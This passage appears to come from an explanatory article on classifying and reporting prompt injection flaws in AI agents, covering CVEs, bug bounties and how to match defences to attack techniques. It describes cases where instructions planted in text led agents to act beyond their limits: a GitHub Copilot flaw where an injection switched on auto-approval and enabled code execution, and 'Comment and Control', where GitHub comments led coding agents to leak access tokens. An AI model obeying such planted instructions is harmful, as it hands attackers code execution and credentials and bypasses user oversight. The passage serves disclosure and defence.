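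An attack's technique can narrow the choice of repair further. Damianakis and Psounis pair each construction class with a type of defence. For instance, they match structural spoofing with a firmer separation between instructions and data, and obfuscation with decoding a text before checking it. In other cases, the best repair has little to do with the attack's wording. A flaw in GitHub Copilot let an injected instruction switch on a setting that approved the agent's actions automatically, and the attacker could then run code. Preventing the agent from changing that setting would block this route whatever the instruction said.

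### Vulnerability numbers and bug bounties

A CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw in a product. A prompt injection flaw can receive one, as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and the GitHub Copilot flaw (CVE-2025-53773) did. Damianakis and Psounis list only these two CVE numbers for their 13 incidents, though some of the other incidents may have them too.

Both cases involved a specific product to repair and a concrete consequence, stolen data in one and code execution in the other. A CVE number identifies the flaw, so a hundred different texts that exploit it can share one number. A jailbreak of a bare model is harder to describe this way because the fault may lie in the model's general training. Two other incidents on the list, involving Slack's AI assistant and an agent called OpenClaw, have MITRE ATLAS numbers, which identify case studies of attacks and aren't a substitute for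 a CVE.

Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, are a separate matter because each company decides what its programme accepts. Researchers have reported injections through HackerOne, a platform many companies use to run bounties. One attack, Comment and Control, hid instructions in the GitHub titles and comments that coding agents read, and could steal an agent's access token. The researchers reported it to both Anthropic and GitHub, but their reports don't establish that either company pays for injections in general, or for jailbreaks.

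A report therefore needs more than the label "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". Comment and Control involved a stolen token, and a security team can assess that theft without first deciding what to call the attack. A useful report identifies the affected product, the instruction or safeguard that failed, and what the attacker gained. Its author has to check the company's current rules before testing and again before filing.
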